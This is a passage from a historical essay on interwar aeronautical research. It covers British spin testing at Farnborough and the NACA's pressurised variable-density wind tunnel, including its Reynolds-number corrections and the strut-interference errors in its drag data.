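Unlike Prandtl's formula, the drawings let a furniture maker or a car firm build an aeroplane without making any design decisions, which was what the army needed in 1914. A firm that could already design gained little from them, and each B.E.2c the army ordered took an order away from a private design. The inquiry's defence was therefore strongest for an emergency in which few firms could design a military aeroplane, and it weakened as the industry grew.

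In 1918 the government renamed the Factory the Royal Aircraft Establishment, partly because the new Royal Air Force had the same initials. Production moved elsewhere, and the last few aircraft left the workshops around the end of the war. Staff fell from 5,052 in 1917–18 to 1,380 in 1920. Aircraft companies responded to the change. The Science Museum Group's *Farnborough Archive* notes that by 1919 several were bringing their new civil aircraft to Farnborough for help with design and handling.

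### The division of labour after 1918

The government reorganised the committee in 1920 and renamed it the Aeronautical Research Committee. Until then its members had been scientists and representatives of the armed services. Now it gained executive functions and seats for outside interests, including the Royal Aeronautical Society and the manufacturers' trade body, the Society of British Aircraft Constructors. The committee cared about basic research, but the Air Ministry wanted development work, so the committee lost influence. In 1925 the ministry set up its own Directorate of Scientific Research, and the committee went back to giving only scientific advice. From then on its members were chosen only for their scientific standing, according to Cranfield University's history of the committee. This was probably because the committee no longer decided how to spend the ministry's money, a decision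 in which firms had a claim to a voice, and its remaining work required scientific expertise.

The committee worked through sub-committees and had 13 of them by 1925. A member of the main committee chaired each one, and the larger ones had specialist panels. The sub-committees drew on work at both sites, and much of Farnborough's research followed the committee's recommendations.

Teddington kept most of the model work. Its staff measured the thrust and torque of a family of propellers whose pitch varied in steps, and later built a wind tunnel that used compressed air. Commercial Motor's *Scientific Research at the NPL* describes two other tunnels of the early 1930s, which blew air at 140 miles an hour past models with a six-foot span. The staff hung the models upside down on wires so that the lift pulled the wires tight and could be measured with weights on a balance.

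Farnborough had an airfield, pilots and workshops. In 1924 a committee under Halahan, which was looking for savings, defined Farnborough's main purpose as a "full-scale aeronautical laboratory" for the Air Ministry. Its other duties included investigating failures, keeping in touch with contractors' research, and checking the strength of new types of aircraft. Its engineers had been breaking airframes since before the war by turning them upside down and piling bags of sand or lead on the wings. The B.E.1 had earned its certificate in March 1912 by carrying three times its normal load without visible damage.

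Metal aircraft needed more precise loading in structural tests. Farnborough asked for a test rig in 1927, and the Treasury refused but was willing to pay for one in industry. The Bristol company took delivery of the rig, used it briefly and passed it on to Farnborough. Tests on such rigs could change a design substantially. The Short company intended the fuselage frames of its Singapore II flying boat to carry 16,000 pounds, but they failed at 3,000. After further tests and redesign, the frames of the Singapore III did not fail until 20,600 pounds and weighed 16 per cent less.

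Most wind tunnels were at Teddington. In 1936 Sir Philip Sassoon, the under-secretary for air, told Parliament that government establishments had 14 tunnels, nine at the NPL and five at Farnborough. Private firms and universities had a few more. The only tunnel that could take a full-size fuselage was at Farnborough. It had opened in April 1935 and had an air stream 24 feet across. The MP who had asked the question complained that a queue for this tunnel was delaying work on the dangers of the "Flying Flea", a tiny aeroplane that amateurs built at home. Hansard records Sassoon's reply that Farnborough would test a Flea as soon as possible if somebody sent one, but that the results would not apply to many other types of Flea.

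### The Reports and Memoranda

The committee published its research in a numbered series, the *Reports and Memoranda* (R&M). A study usually reached the committee as an internal paper with a "T" number, went to a sub-committee or panel for discussion, and received an R&M number if the committee released it. *The Longitudinal Control of "X" Aeroplanes* (Glauert, 1919) has both numbers on its cover, T.1286 and R&M 632, along with the addresses of the government shops that sold it. Reports opened with a summary under standard headings, so a designer could tell from a few lines whether to read the rest. *Preliminary Investigation of Multiplane Interference Applied to Propeller Theory* (Wood and Glauert, 1918), for example, begins with "Reasons for enquiry".

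The reports' readers included service departments, aircraft firms and foreign laboratories. Some reports contained design tools, such as a quick way to calculate a propeller's performance from six charts. Others, such as the monographs on flutter, set out theory. Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing or tail.

Much of what Farnborough learned never reached the public series. The Farnborough Air Sciences Museum's *Royal Aircraft Factory & RAE Reports on Microfilm* counts more than 25,000 Farnborough reports from before 1950, whereas the series, which also carried the NPL's work, had only reached number 2,906 by 1952. Many of the internal reports covered single aircraft and would have interested few outsiders, but some omissions mattered. In 1932 Farnborough tested a trade journal's suggestion that a V-shaped tail would help an aeroplane recover from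 a spin, and found that it did not. The results stayed unpublished until 1936, and in the meantime any designer could have wasted money on the same idea. The journal learned of the tests by chance that year and asked the experimenter for an account, which became Stephens's *The Vee Tail in Spin*.

### Spinning: from accidents to a design rule

A spin is a steep, turning descent with the wings stalled. In *The Aeroplane Spin Motion*, Hoff (2014) dates the first documented recovery to August 1912, when Lieutenant W. Parke, close to the ground and with no other ideas left, pushed the rudder against the turn. *Flight* reported the recovery that month, but wartime pilots still crashed because nobody had given them reliable instructions.

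Farnborough began its study of spinning with flight tests. Major F. W. Gooden deliberately spun an F.E.8 fighter in August 1916. Frederick Lindemann, a physicist who had learned to fly the previous autumn, spun several Factory types in the summer of 1917. He fixed streamers to a rod between the wing struts to show the angle of the airflow, and recorded speed, height lost and acceleration. In a March 1918 report, Lindemann, Hermann Glauert and Harris established that the wings were beyond the stalling angle during a spin and that the motion could be steady.

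The NPL supplied the reason why the rotation keeps going. In 1918 Relf and Lavender mounted a wing in a wind tunnel so that it could roll freely, and beyond the stall it turned by itself. When a wing rolls, the side moving down meets the air at a steeper angle. Below the stall this gives it more lift, which stops the roll. Beyond the stall it gives less lift, and the roll speeds up. For a small disturbance, the wing is unstable if

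dC_L/dα + C_D < 0

where α is the angle of attack in radians. Drag opposes the roll a little, so lift has to fall fast enough with angle to overcome it. With a drag coefficient of 0.3, a loss of 0.0052 in the lift coefficient per degree is sufficient.

After the war a more dangerous kind of spin appeared. In an ordinary spin the aeroplane pointed steeply down and turned once in about three seconds. In a flat spin it lay within 10 to 20 degrees of the horizontal and turned once a second, and the usual controls often failed to stop it. Pilots with parachutes now survived to describe it. In 1924 the committee asked its stability and control panel to investigate the accidents, which led to a paper by Bryant and Gates, *The Spinning of Aeroplanes*. Their full-scale data came mostly from Farnborough and their model data from the NPL. They showed that the masses in the nose and tail of a spinning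 aeroplane tend to swing outwards, which lifts the nose. At a given attitude, this effect grows with the square of the rate of turn, so a spin three times as fast pushes the nose up nine times as hard. A fast spin therefore tends to become flat.

Theory could explain the flat spin but could not reliably predict which new aeroplanes would get stuck in one. Stephens (1931), in *Free Model Spinning Researches*, set the goal of giving designers enough understanding to build aeroplanes that would not spin by accident and would recover at once if they did. Farnborough's staff tried free models in the old balloon shed, then built a vertical tunnel 12 feet across. Air blew upwards as fast as the model fell, so the model stayed in front of the observers as it spun. A delay mechanism moved its rudder and elevator partway through the spin, and nets caught the model.

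The balsa models had to have the right weight as well as the right shape. Gravity accelerates a model and an aircraft equally, and the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, so a 1/25-scale model has to do everything five times as quickly. *The Spinning of Model Aircraft and the Prediction of Full-Scale Spin* (Pringle and Harper, 1956) gives the ratios below. The last column applies them to a model of an aircraft flying near the ground.

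| Quantity | Model value ÷ aircraft value, at scale 1/n | At scale 1/25 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1/n | 1/25 |
| Time for one turn | 1/√n | 1/5 |
| Speed of fall | 1/√n | 1/5 |
| Rate of rotation | √n | 5 |
| Mass | 1/n³ | 1/15,625 |

To represent an aircraft at altitude, where the air is thinner, the staff made the model heavier.

The Reynolds number could not be matched in this way. Because the model was smaller and slower, its Reynolds number was between 1/32 and 1/115 of the aircraft's. Real aircraft proved harder to bring out of a spin than their models. In 1934 Gates and Stephens introduced a correction, a small vane on a wire beyond the inner wing tip that pushed the model further into the spin. A model that recovered despite the vane had some margin for scale effect. The correction was empirical and depended on the procedure. One model's limit was 22 units of applied moment when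 the staff started with spins it could stop and increased the moment, but 30 when they started with spins it could not stop and reduced the moment.

By 1937 Farnborough had tested enough models for Finn to look for a rule that a designer could apply to a drawing. Finn used two quantities. One measures how strongly the fuselage and tail resist being swung sideways through the air:

∫ n h x² dx

Here h is the depth of the body in side view, x is the distance from the centre of gravity, and n is a weight. The weight is 2 for area below the tailplane, because the air there is effective, 0 for area in the tailplane's wake, and 1 for everything else. To find the wake, the designer draws a line at 60 degrees to the tailplane from its front edge and another at 30 degrees from its rear edge. A square metre of side area five metres behind the centre of gravity contributes 25 units, or 50 if it is under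 the tailplane, or none if it is in the wake. Moving the tailplane could therefore help more than enlarging the fin. The other quantity is the area of rudder outside the wake, multiplied by its distance from the centre of gravity.

Finn plotted both against a number describing how the aircraft's mass was distributed. Models with low values mostly failed to recover, and straight lines roughly separated them from the rest. These lines became a minimum standard, but Finn warned that secondary factors decided the outcome across a wide band, and advised designers to provide about twice the minimum. In 1940 Tye and Fagg extended the rule to full-size aircraft and adjusted the weights.

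Any designer with a side view of the aircraft, a ruler and the mass figures could apply the rule, but it was unreliable near the boundary. The Typhoon and the Tempest, two similar Hawker fighters, both scored slightly below the line, yet only the Typhoon gave trouble. The Spitfire scored well below it and still recovered satisfactorily. Pringle and Harper blame simplifications in the rule. It ignored the fuselage's cross-sectional shape, although tests in 1935 had shown that changing only this could raise the resistance to rotation from 10 units to 35. The 1940 sample also contained few round fuselages, and its average wing loading was about 21 pounds per square foot. Later fighters were rounder and more heavily loaded, so designers were using the rule outside the range of its data. Doubling the margin was a poor remedy, because a fin twice as large as necessary adds weight and drag.

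Farnborough therefore went on testing individual designs. Between 1939 and 1947 it spun models of about 40, from more than a dozen firms. Pringle and Harper thought these tests gave a somewhat finer answer than the rule, and firms could get the results before building the aeroplane. But they regretted that the free-spinning tunnel had displaced the rolling balance, which measures the forces on a model as it rotates, because those forces would have explained the failures. Routine testing had left less time for research that might have reduced the need for such tests.

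### From reports to requirements and data sheets

Designers working to a deadline could not read hundreds of reports and decide which were still valid. In November 1916 Farnborough issued a six-page pamphlet, "Design Requirements for Airplanes", which Rood treats as the first version of Air Publication 970, the government's handbook of requirements for military aircraft. The handbook turned research into requirements that designers had to meet. Its spinning requirements, for example, were less strict for aircraft above a certain weight, except for fighters, which were likely to spin in the course of their duties.

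AP970 also brought Prandtl's wing theory into British drawing offices. A designer sizing a wing spar needs to know how the load is spread along the span, because load near the tip bends the wing more than the same load near the fuselage. Engineers used to treat each slice of a tapered wing as if its neighbours did not affect it. AP970's *The Aerodynamic Load Distribution on Tapered and Twisted Wings* replaced this with a procedure based on Prandtl's theory, which accounts for the effect of neighbouring slices. It also accepted an alternative method from R&M 1643, so designers could use a method from a research report to meet a government requirement.

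Requirements specified what an aeroplane had to withstand, but firms still needed figures for their calculations. From 1940 the Royal Aeronautical Society's technical department collected these in data sheets. Each reduced the results of many reports to a few curves or a short method for one quantity, and engineers could replace a single sheet when better measurements arrived. The service later became the Engineering Sciences Data Unit (ESDU), which extended the format to other branches of engineering.

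## How did pressurised wind tunnels work, and could designers trust their numbers?

Farnborough's staff used an empirical correction to make up for the low Reynolds numbers of their spinning models. The NACA had the same problem with wings in its first wind tunnel, at Langley Field. The test section was five feet across, so the widest practical model was about three and a half feet wide, or one-twentieth of full size. Hansen reports that in the autumn of 1920, soon after completing the tunnel, the staff found that they could not apply its results to real aeroplanes. The Reynolds numbers were about 20 times too low, and the factor that engineers usually used to scale up such results was largely unreliable.

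The errors were most serious at an aeroplane's lowest and highest speeds. Maximum lift determines the landing speed and minimum drag limits the top speed, and both depend heavily on the boundary layer, which changes with Reynolds number.

### Compressing the air

An engineer can raise the Reynolds number twentyfold by making the speed, the size or the density 20 times larger, but the costs differ enormously. The power needed to drive air through a tunnel grows with the density of the air, with the cross-section of the stream and with the cube of the speed. For a five-foot tunnel running at 50 miles an hour, the choices look like this:

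| Change | What the laboratory would have to build | Power needed | Wind pressure on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the speed | A tunnel running at 1,000 mph, faster than sound | 8,000 times | 400 times |
| 20 times the size | A tunnel 100 feet across | 400 times | Unchanged |
| 20 times the density | A five-foot tunnel inside a pressure tank | 20 times | 20 times |

Max Munk, who had proved the minimum for induced drag at Göttingen, proposed the pressure tank. By 1921 he was a technical assistant in the NACA's Washington office. Munk (1921), in *On a New Type of Wind Tunnel*, first considered replacing air with another fluid. Water's ratio of viscosity to density is only a thirteenth of air's, which would help a great deal. But water is so dense that pushing it through a large tunnel would take too much power, and no model could withstand the force. Carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide)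 was the only gas Munk knew of that was better than air, but he thought the improvement too small to justify sealing the tunnel and storing the gas.

Compressed air avoids these problems because its density rises in proportion to pressure while its viscosity hardly changes. A gas is viscous because its molecules move between faster and slower layers, carrying their momentum with them. Compression puts more molecules in each layer, but each travels a shorter distance before hitting another, and the two effects cancel.

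The standard wing model in Munk's tunnel had a chord of 5 inches, or 0.127 metres. At 50 miles an hour (22.4 metres per second) in ordinary air,

Re = 1.225 × 22.4 × 0.127 / 0.0000179 ≈ 195,000

At 20 atmospheres the air density is 24.5 kilograms per cubic metre instead of 1.225, and the Reynolds number is about 3.9 million. Actual tests came close to this Reynolds number. Jacobs's *Characteristics of Propeller Sections Tested in the Variable Density Wind Tunnel* reports measurements of six sections at Reynolds numbers of about 170,000 at 1 atmosphere and 3.7 million at 20 atmospheres.

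The example aircraft from the earlier sections, with a chord of 2 metres, stalls at 23 metres per second and a Reynolds number of just over three million. The new tunnel could therefore match its Reynolds number at landing. At 60 metres per second the same wing reaches 8.2 million, more than twice the tunnel's maximum, so designers still had to extrapolate to estimate drag at high speed.

Munk was not alone in thinking of a different fluid. Wladimir Margoulis, a former collaborator of Joukowski, proposed a closed tunnel filled with carbon dioxide in a Paris journal in November 1920. Margoulis (1921), in *A New Method of Testing in Wind Tunnels*, estimated that existing tunnels fell short of flight Reynolds numbers by a factor of 15 to 25. Munk's paper came out in June 1921, but he had already suggested a tunnel at 100 atmospheres to the Zeppelin company before he emigrated in 1920. The question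 of priority became a national one when Britain built a pressurised tunnel of its own. In 1932 H. E. Wimperis, vice-president of the Royal Aeronautical Society, said that British engineers had worked from Margoulis's paper and had a design before they heard of Munk's. Walter Diehl of the US Navy thought this unfair and had no doubt that the idea was Munk's. On Hansen's dates, Margoulis was first to publish the idea of a fluid with less viscosity for its density, and Munk was probably first to propose compressing air. (Hansen writes at one point that both schemes needed a lower ratio of density to viscosity. They needed a higher one.)

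### What pressure cannot match

Equal Reynolds numbers produce the same flow only if nothing else differs. In a pressurised tunnel, the ratio of the air's speed to the speed of sound still differed from that in flight, because the speed of sound depends on temperature and hardly at all on pressure. An airflow of 50 miles an hour over a model is about a fifteenth of the speed of sound, while an aircraft's speed of 134 miles an hour is less than a fifth. Air behaves almost as if it were incompressible at both speeds, so Munk could reasonably ignore the difference for wings. It mattered for propellers, whose tips ran close to the speed of sound. Jacobs's tests of propeller sections could show the effect of scale, but not the effect of such high speeds at the tips.

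Munk also acknowledged that experimenters sometimes got quite different results at the same Reynolds number. Some flows have more than one possible pattern, and a slight change in the model's shape, the smoothness of its surface or the turbulence of the air (its small eddies and cross-currents) determines which one appears. Munk argued that the flow round the full-size aircraft would be just as sensitive, so two apparently identical aeroplanes might perform differently. He therefore considered a test that revealed this sensitivity to be a success.

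This argument works better for rough surfaces than for turbulence. Two aeroplanes from the same factory may well have different finishes, but both fly through air that is normally much smoother than the air in a wind tunnel, which has just passed through a fan and round several corners. Tunnel turbulence therefore shifts results in a consistent direction and does not average out. Munk knew that some tunnels were more turbulent than others. He described the older tunnel at Göttingen as "exceedingly turbulent", and complained that tunnel designers often took care only to make the speed uniform.

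Frederick Norton, Langley's chief physicist, argued against Munk's tunnel because flight tests could supply data at high Reynolds numbers without such an expensive machine. The NACA's executive committee approved it anyway in March 1921. In April Norton wrote to headquarters that the air would have little room to turn inside the tank. He expected the flow to be less steady than in an ordinary tunnel and the tests considerably less accurate. But Langley had no other practical way to test a long series of wings near full-scale Reynolds numbers, because building a new full-size wing for every shape would have been slow and costly.

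### Inside the tank

A shipyard in nearby Newport News made the tank for the variable-density tunnel (VDT) and sent it to Langley by rail in February 1922. Hansen writes that the tunnel began operating in October 1922. Jacobs and Abbott's *The N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Wind Tunnel* says it was completed in March 1923, so the earliest tests probably took place while workers were still finishing it. The staff began testing their first series of wing sections in 1923.

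Jacobs and Abbott describe the rebuilt tunnel. The tank had riveted steel walls like those of a steam boiler and could hold 21 atmospheres. With its contents it weighed about 100 tons. Air blew past the model through a central passage and returned through a ring-shaped passage around it, reversing direction twice on every circuit. The balance measuring the forces sat in still air between the two passages. Compressors took about 70 minutes to fill the tank to 20 atmospheres, and oil sealed the hole where the propeller shaft came through the wall.

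Nobody could reach the model during a test. Two observers watched through small windows and used electric motors to slide weights along three beams, one each for lift, drag and pitching moment. A third person set the conditions and recorded the readings. The recorder could choose an airspeed at which the counters on the beams showed the coefficients directly, or simple multiples of them. The recorder also plotted the points during the test, so almost as soon as the run ended, the laboratory had a curve in the form designers used.

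The models had to be strong as well as accurate. In the worked example, a wing of 5 by 30 inches with a lift coefficient of 1.5 carries about 45 newtons in ordinary air and nearly 900 at 20 atmospheres, roughly the weight of a large man. Langley made its models from heat-treated duralumin, an aluminium alloy. The staff plotted the shape to a thousandth of an inch, a machine cut the model by following a template six times the size of its section, and workers polished off the tool marks by hand. This routine made it practical to measure long series of related shapes, including the 78 airfoils whose results the NACA published in 1933.

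In August 1927 a broken light bulb started a fire that destroyed the wooden tunnel but did little harm to the tank. The staff rebuilt the tunnel in fireproof materials with an open test section, where the air crossed a gap with no walls. They had this version running by April 1928 and gave it a new balance in January 1929. The tunnel vibrated, the airspeed was unsteady, and stray air currents disturbed the balance. So they rebuilt it again, with a closed test section and a stiffer structure, and finished in December 1930. They also replaced the old drive motor, whose speed had followed every small fluctuation in the frequency of the electricity supply.

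After these changes the airspeed varied by no more than half a per cent across the span of the largest model, and the direction by less than half a degree. These are good figures, but they describe the average flow at each point, and a stream with an even average can still be full of small eddies. Jacobs, who headed the VDT section, eventually confirmed Norton's warning when he told Langley's engineer-in-charge that the basic design ruled out the steady, uniform stream engineers had come to expect.

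The tunnel nevertheless made Langley's reputation. C. G. Grey, the editor who had campaigned against the Royal Aircraft Factory, visited in the late 1920s. He annoyed his British colleagues by announcing that only the Langley staff had so far got anything like accurate results from wind tunnels.

### The effective Reynolds number

Jacobs had a way to keep using the data. Eddies in a wind tunnel affect a wing much as Prandtl's wire had affected a sphere. The boundary layer turns turbulent farther forward than it should, as it would on a larger or faster wing in smooth air. Jacobs reasoned that a test in a turbulent stream corresponds to flight at a higher Reynolds number than the one in the tunnel, and called this higher value the effective Reynolds number:

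Re(effective) = turbulence factor × Re(test)

For the VDT the factor was 2.6, the highest of any tunnel at Langley. A test at a Reynolds number of 3.15 million therefore counted as one at 8.2 million, the value for the example aircraft at 60 metres per second. The tunnel's results now applied to high-speed flight as well as landing, although the machine itself had not changed.

Drag required a second adjustment. An early change to turbulent flow imitates a higher Reynolds number, but friction within the turbulent layer still depends on the actual speed, size and density in the tunnel. Friction coefficients fall as the Reynolds number rises, so the measured drag was too high for the adjusted Reynolds number. The staff at first subtracted 0.0011 from the drag coefficient of every wing, a large correction when the minimum drag coefficient of a thin section was 0.007 or 0.008.

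Hansen describes the evidence for the effective Reynolds number as a slender empirical correlation. A single multiplier has to account for eddies of many sizes and work for different shapes, some of which stall because of the flow near the nose and others because of the flow near the tail. All the Langley tunnel groups soon adopted the idea, especially for maximum lift. It was a sensible way to plot results from several tunnels on one graph, but the effective Reynolds numbers that designers read on these charts, such as 8.2 million, were estimates.

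### Thick wings in the Full-Scale Tunnel

The best check on the VDT came from Langley's Full-Scale Tunnel, which needed no such allowance. Congress paid for it in February 1929, and Langley completed it in May 1931 for just over a million dollars. Its air stream was 30 feet high and 60 feet wide, large enough for a real fighter with its engine running. The staff found so little turbulence in the tunnel that they thought designers could ignore the effect.

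In tests of large wings in the Full-Scale Tunnel, drag rose with thickness much more slowly than expected from Variable Density Tunnel (VDT) data. This discrepancy mattered when deciding how thick to make the inner part of a monoplane's wing, because the bending load is greatest next to the fuselage and a deep spar is most useful there. Some of the Full-Scale Tunnel's supporters claimed that VDT results had little to do with flight, and that only tests of full-size wings could give correct airfoil data. The VDT group replied that their tunnel was the cheapest way to compare a large number of related sections.

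The VDT group were right about the cost, but their defence assumed that the tunnel's errors were much the same for every wing section and would therefore cancel when a designer compared two wings. An error that grows with thickness remains in the comparison when a designer is choosing between a thicker and a thinner wing.

*Airfoil Section Data Obtained in the N.A.C.A. Variable-Density Tunnel* (Jacobs and Abbott, 1939) traced the false trend mainly to the struts that held up the model. People at Langley had previously blamed mostly turbulence. *Tests of N.A.C.A. 0009, 0012, and 0018 Airfoils* (Goett and Bullivant) reported measurements from the Full-Scale Tunnel on three symmetrical sections, whose last two digits give the thickness as a percentage of the chord. Part of the evidence came from the 0012 wing, to which the staff of both tunnels glued strings that forced the boundary layer to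 turn turbulent at the same place in each tunnel. If turbulence had caused the disagreement between the tunnels, the strings should have removed most of it, but the results still differed by too much for errors in the effective Reynolds number to explain.

Another clue came from the Full-Scale Tunnel, where two ways of measuring drag disagreed. A balance measures the force on the wing directly. The other method measures how much the wing has slowed the air behind it and calculates the drag from the lost momentum. The difference suggested that the supports added drag, and that this extra drag increased with the thickness of the wing. Tests with additional dummy supports confirmed this, and Jacobs and Abbott went back to look for the same effect in the VDT.

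The VDT staff had always subtracted the drag of the struts themselves. They measured it with the struts inside a hollow dummy wing that did not touch the balance. This accounted for the wing's effect on the struts, but not for the struts' effect on the wing, which the staff usually neglected. An earlier attempt to find this effect on two sections had been inconclusive. With a better balance, Jacobs and Abbott now tested each wing three times:

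1. on the usual struts;
2. on the usual struts with a set of wires and a rear support added;
3. on the wires and rear support alone.

The difference between the first two measurements gave the drag of the added supports. Subtracting this from the third gave the wing's drag without struts nearby, which they could compare with the ordinary result. They did this for five symmetrical sections, from 12 to 40 per cent thick, and three cambered ones.

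The extra drag rose smoothly with thickness. Jacobs and Abbott thought it was largely a buoyancy effect, in which the struts disturb the pressure along the stream so that it pushes the wing downstream, and pushes a thick wing harder. Camber made little difference, and they could therefore correct the published figures for other common sections from a single curve. The results for two of the thicker sections show how far the minimum drag coefficients moved:

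| Section | First published | After allowing for turbulence and wing tips | Corrected in 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NACA 0018 | 0.0108 | 0.0088 | 0.0071 |
| NACA 0025 | 0.0143 | 0.0119 | 0.0092 |
| Extra drag of the thicker section | 0.0035 | 0.0031 | 0.0021 |

The last step combined the strut correction with a revised allowance for turbulence. It reduced the difference between the sections by 0.0010, while the earlier adjustments had reduced it by 0.0004.

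On the example aircraft, with its 2-metre chord, going from the 0018 to the 0025 would deepen the wing from 36 to 50 centimetres. For the same bending load, this reduces the forces in the top and bottom of a full-depth spar by 28 per cent. The extra drag at 60 metres per second was 154 newtons by the original figures, which takes about 12 horsepower to overcome, and 93 newtons by the corrected figures, which takes between 7 and 8. A designer using the old data would have overestimated the extra drag from a deeper, lighter spar by about two-thirds.

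The best choice of section changed only a little. Jacobs and Abbott judged sections by the ratio of maximum lift to minimum drag. For the NACA's popular 230 series, the best thickness rose from 11 to 12.5 per cent of the chord with a split flap (a panel that swings down from under the wing for landing) and hardly changed without flaps. But the penalty for exceeding the best thickness was now much lower, so designers who wanted a deep spar for structural reasons had more freedom to use one.

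Jacobs and Abbott openly explained why the error had lasted. The VDT's first users had wanted good comparisons quickly and put less weight on absolute accuracy. They knew that the struts might interfere, but expected this to change how sections ranked only if the sections were very sensitive. They also thought the turbulence might be useful, since the rough surfaces of real wings would produce turbulent boundary layers anyway. The 1939 report gave designers corrected curves for the commonly used sections and methods for correcting others. It also included a warning that corrections were unlikely ever to make the VDT's data satisfactory. Langley planned to measure the sections again in better conditions, which a low-turbulence tunnel later made possible.

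### The compressed-air tunnel at Teddington

Britain's pressurised tunnel gave designers an independent check on the NACA's figures. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *150 years of wind tunnels* dates the tunnel's first use to 1933. The NPL tested some of the NACA's sections in it, and Jacobs and Abbott compared the results with their own corrected figures.

The two tunnels agreed satisfactorily for the thick 0025 but not for the 0012, a much more typical wing section. The 0012's minimum drag coefficient kept falling in the VDT as the Reynolds number rose, but at Teddington it stopped falling at the higher Reynolds numbers. The NPL had tried models with hand-finished and with chromium-plated surfaces, so a single badly finished model is unlikely to explain the difference. Measurements from a German tunnel on another NACA family also showed drag falling more slowly than in the VDT.

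Both laboratories reached high Reynolds numbers by compressing the air, but their results there disagreed. Differences in turbulence and surface finish, the two influences Munk had set aside in 1921, are plausible causes because both affect where the boundary layer turns turbulent. The comparison could not separate their effects from those of other faults in either tunnel.

The disagreement mattered most for large aircraft. A transport with a 4-metre chord flying at 80 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 22 million, well beyond the VDT's effective value, so its designer had to extend the drag curve with a formula. If drag levelled off as it did at Teddington, a designer using the formula would overestimate how fast the aircraft could fly. Jacobs and Abbott admitted that the comparison cast doubt on their recommended formula, but they had no better one to suggest.

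### The same wing in different laboratories

Most designers in the 1920s did not have pressurised-tunnel figures for every section they were considering, so they wanted to know whether they could compare reports from different laboratories. The NACA's *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Aerofoils—II*, a continuation of its 1920 digest, warned that results from different laboratories were not strictly comparable, even after correction for the size and speed of the models, because each laboratory had its own methods. During the war, the French army's technical service had sent French manufacturers results from both the NPL and Gustave Eiffel's laboratory, and the manufacturers wrongly concluded from the difference that the sections tested by the NPL were better.

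Much of the trouble came from the way each laboratory held its models. According to the *Joint Report on Standardization Tests on NPL RAF15 Airfoil Model*, British experimenters had found no way to support a wing from its centre without considerably disturbing the air. Even with the best arrangement, an error of about 20 per cent of the minimum drag remained after they subtracted the drag of the spindle. Two tunnels seldom agreed well even when they used the same kind of support, and many engineers came to distrust wind tunnels altogether.

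To compare results from different tunnels, the British Aeronautical Research Committee organised international trials after the war and prepared a standard wing for each laboratory to test. The wing measured 36 inches by 6 and had the R.A.F. 15 section. The NPL and Farnborough tested it first, and French laboratories had reported by 1923. In the United States, the Bureau of Standards, Langley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the army's McCook Field tested it. The American results generally agreed quite satisfactorily, with two exceptions. The investigators attributed both to known errors in the corrections for those tests and concluded that agreement depended more on technique than on the tunnel.

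That was encouraging, because a laboratory can improve its technique without building a new tunnel. But the trials could detect only errors that differed between laboratories. If every laboratory tested a six-inch wing at a low Reynolds number, they could all agree closely on a maximum lift coefficient that no full-size wing would have. The VDT could help because its staff could change the Reynolds number by varying the pressure. Higgins (1927), in *Tests of the N.P.L. airship models in the variable density wind tunnel*, tested the NPL's standard airship hulls at Reynolds numbers from 110,000 to 5 million and compared the results with earlier tests. Scale could not explain a disagreement with another tunnel at the low end of this range, and the staff could see how scale changed the result as they raised the Reynolds number.

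By the end of the decade the range of test conditions was very wide. Louden, in *Collection of Wind-Tunnel Data on Commonly Used Wing Sections*, gathered results for 15 sections from five tunnels on behalf of the US Navy:

| Tunnel | Model, chord × span | Airspeed | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Navy Yard | 5 × 30 in | 40 mph | 156,000 |
| MIT | 6 × 36 in | 40 mph | 187,000 |
| McCook Field | 6 × 36 in | 80 mph | 374,000 |
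| Göttingen, large tunnel | 7.9 × 39.4 in | 67 mph | 412,000 |
| Langley VDT, at 20 atmospheres | 5 × 30 in | 52 mph | 3,600,000 |

Louden expressed all the results in the same coefficients and corrected them for the effect of the tunnel walls, which many of the original reports had not done. But calculation could not remove all the differences, because the sections had no exact specifications and two laboratories testing a "Clark Y" might have used models of slightly different shapes.

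A designer could not correct for the scale effect with a single multiplier, because it depended on the type of section. Louden quoted a rough classification from earlier Langley work. Highly cambered or very thick sections, such as the Göttingen 387, gave very high lift in small tunnels, but their maximum lift usually fell as the Reynolds number rose. Moderately cambered sections, such as the Clark Y and the R.A.F. 15, improved a little as it rose. Low-lift sections with a convex underside, such as the NACA's M-6, usually gained a great deal of maximum lift and lost some drag. Small tunnels therefore made the first type look better than it was and the last type look worse, so a designer who ranked sections by their results could choose the wrong one even if every measurement was accurate.

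Louden advised designers to compare sections only within one laboratory and at one Reynolds number, and to use the VDT's figures whenever they existed, because flight tests had confirmed them. This was good advice for avoiding scale effects, which were large in the older tunnels. But Louden wrote before Langley had traced the interference from the struts, so designers who followed the advice when choosing a thick wing used VDT drag figures that were too high.

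## How did the NACA's airfoil families become a design catalogue?

Louden's advice to compare wing sections only within one laboratory and at one Reynolds number was hard to follow in the 1920s, because no laboratory had yet measured a wide range of related sections near the Reynolds numbers of flight. Between 1920 and 1933, the NACA filled this gap. It began by collecting other laboratories' results and ended with a family of sections so regular that an engineer could draw any one from its number.

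### The index charts of 1920

The NACA's 1920 digest, *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Aerofoils*, covered 214 numbered sections. It converted all the results to the same coefficients and plotted each section as a point on four index charts. One, for fast aeroplanes, showed minimum drag against the lift-to-drag ratio at a quarter of the maximum lift. Another, for slow, efficient machines, showed the best lift-to-drag ratio against maximum lift. A third, for a good climb or a long range, was similar but used the ratio at two-thirds of the maximum lift. The fourth showed the average depth available for a spar against maximum lift, because a deep spar and a small wing both save weight. The best sections lay farthest from the lower left-hand corner on every chart.

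These charts let a designer weigh two requirements at a glance, but the measurements came from MIT, the Washington Navy Yard, the NPL, Eiffel's laboratory and an Italian one. Using the charts to choose between a British and a French section meant making a comparison that the compilers themselves called unwise. The charts also did not show how to improve a section, since two neighbouring points could belong to quite different shapes. The NACA kept adding to the collection and eventually reached a sixth part, *Aerodynamic Characteristics of Airfoils-VI*, but the extra points did not supply a rule connecting shape with performance.

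### Propellers and parameter variation

Five of the 214 sections came from propeller blades that William Durand, a Stanford professor and member of the NACA, had used in a more orderly experiment. During the First World War, Durand and a colleague, Everett Lesley, tested 48 model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford. They changed the features that define a blade's shape according to a plan, and ran the models at different airspeeds and rates of rotation. In this method, called parameter variation, the experimenter repeatedly measures a device's performance while changing its defining features or operating conditions in a planned order.

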